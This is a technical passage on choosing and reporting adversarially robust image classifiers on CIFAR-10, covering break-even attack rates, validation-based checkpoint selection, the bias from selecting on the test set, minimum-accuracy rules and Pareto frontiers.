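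By the break-even formula, the collapsed network is better than the healthy one if attacks affect fewer than 17.5% of inputs. But an ordinary network of the same design, with about 93% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% on attacked ones, is better than both if attacks affect fewer than about 31% of inputs, so the collapsed network is never the best of the three.

A ten-step attack on the validation set usually reveals the collapse at once. Pan uses it both to select checkpoints and to repair training. If validation robustness drops more than 8 points below its best value, the program resets the network to a running average of its earlier parameters. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, compared with two of four without it. But in one collapsed run, validation robustness stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so a final test with a stronger attack is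 still necessary. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), for example, uses PGD on the validation set during training and AutoAttack on the finished models.

### Why the test set should not decide

Choosing the model with the best test result and then reporting that result makes it look better than it is. Each measured robust accuracy is the true value plus some luck, and the highest of several measurements has probably had good luck. Suppose that a number of models all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and that their sampling errors are independent. The best one will then score, on average:

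| Number of models | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.3% |

Choosing a model on the test set improves the reported result less when the candidates are checkpoints of one run, because they tend to make mistakes on the same images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose a checkpoint for a small CIFAR-10 network. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, and the lowest of any checkpoint was 46.7%, so choosing on the test set would have improved the reported result by only 0.2 points. That difference is small compared with the loss from robust overfitting, but it is enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal methods.

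The solution is to choose a model on the validation set, then test only that model, once, on the test set. Public rankings make this difficult because every entry uses the same test images and developers can see which methods have done well on them.

### Minimum requirements

A developer may prefer to set a minimum for one measure and maximise the other. In the running example, the result depends on which measure has the minimum and where it lies:

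| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy with accuracy of at least 0.85 | A |
| Highest robust accuracy with accuracy of at least 0.8 | B |
| Highest accuracy with robust accuracy of at least 0.5 | B |
| Highest stability with accuracy of at least 0.5 | C |

A minimum makes sense when an external requirement sets it, such as a contract that requires 85% accuracy. Using a minimum can also lead to a model that doesn't maximize any weighted sum of accuracy and robustness, like model E in the discussion of training.

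If the minimum is only a rough preference, however, a tiny difference in accuracy can rule out a much more robust model. With a minimum of 0.85, a model with an accuracy of 0.849 and a robust accuracy of 0.7 is rejected in favor of one with 0.85 and 0.3. By the break-even formula, the second model is better only if attacks affect fewer than one input in 400. Sampling error makes this worse, since a model whose true accuracy is exactly the minimum will pass on only about half of test sets. A cautious developer can require the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy to exceed the minimum.

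Developers can also use the break-even share to check a minimum accuracy requirement. Requiring an accuracy of 0.85 means choosing A over B, which maximises expected accuracy only if attacks affect fewer than 25% of inputs. A developer who expects attacks on a larger share should either lower the minimum or have a separate reason for it.

### Reporting the whole frontier

Someone who publishes models for others to use cannot know the users' attack rates or minimum requirements, but can report every model on the Pareto frontier and let users choose. In the running example, the frontier for accuracy and robust accuracy contains A and B but not C, because B beats C on both measures. The frontier for accuracy and stability contains all three, so a frontier can include a useless model if one of its measures counts stable mistakes in a model's favor.

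The frontier becomes easier to use with break-even shares attached. Among the CIFAR-10 models discussed earlier, Wu and colleagues' transformer beats both Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet and the MixedNUTS combination on accuracy and robust accuracy. Three models remain, if attacks on the best ordinary model always succeed:

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best choice if attacks affect |
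|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 99.5% | 0% | under 5% of inputs |
| Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 5% to 87% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | over 87% |

The MeanSparse network has the highest robust accuracy, but it is the best choice only if more than 87% of inputs are under attack. Its lead over the transformer in robust accuracy is 31 images out of 10,000, well within sampling error. If the true lead were a full percentage point, the 87% threshold would fall to about 68%. If there were no true lead, the transformer would be the better choice at any attack rate above 5%.
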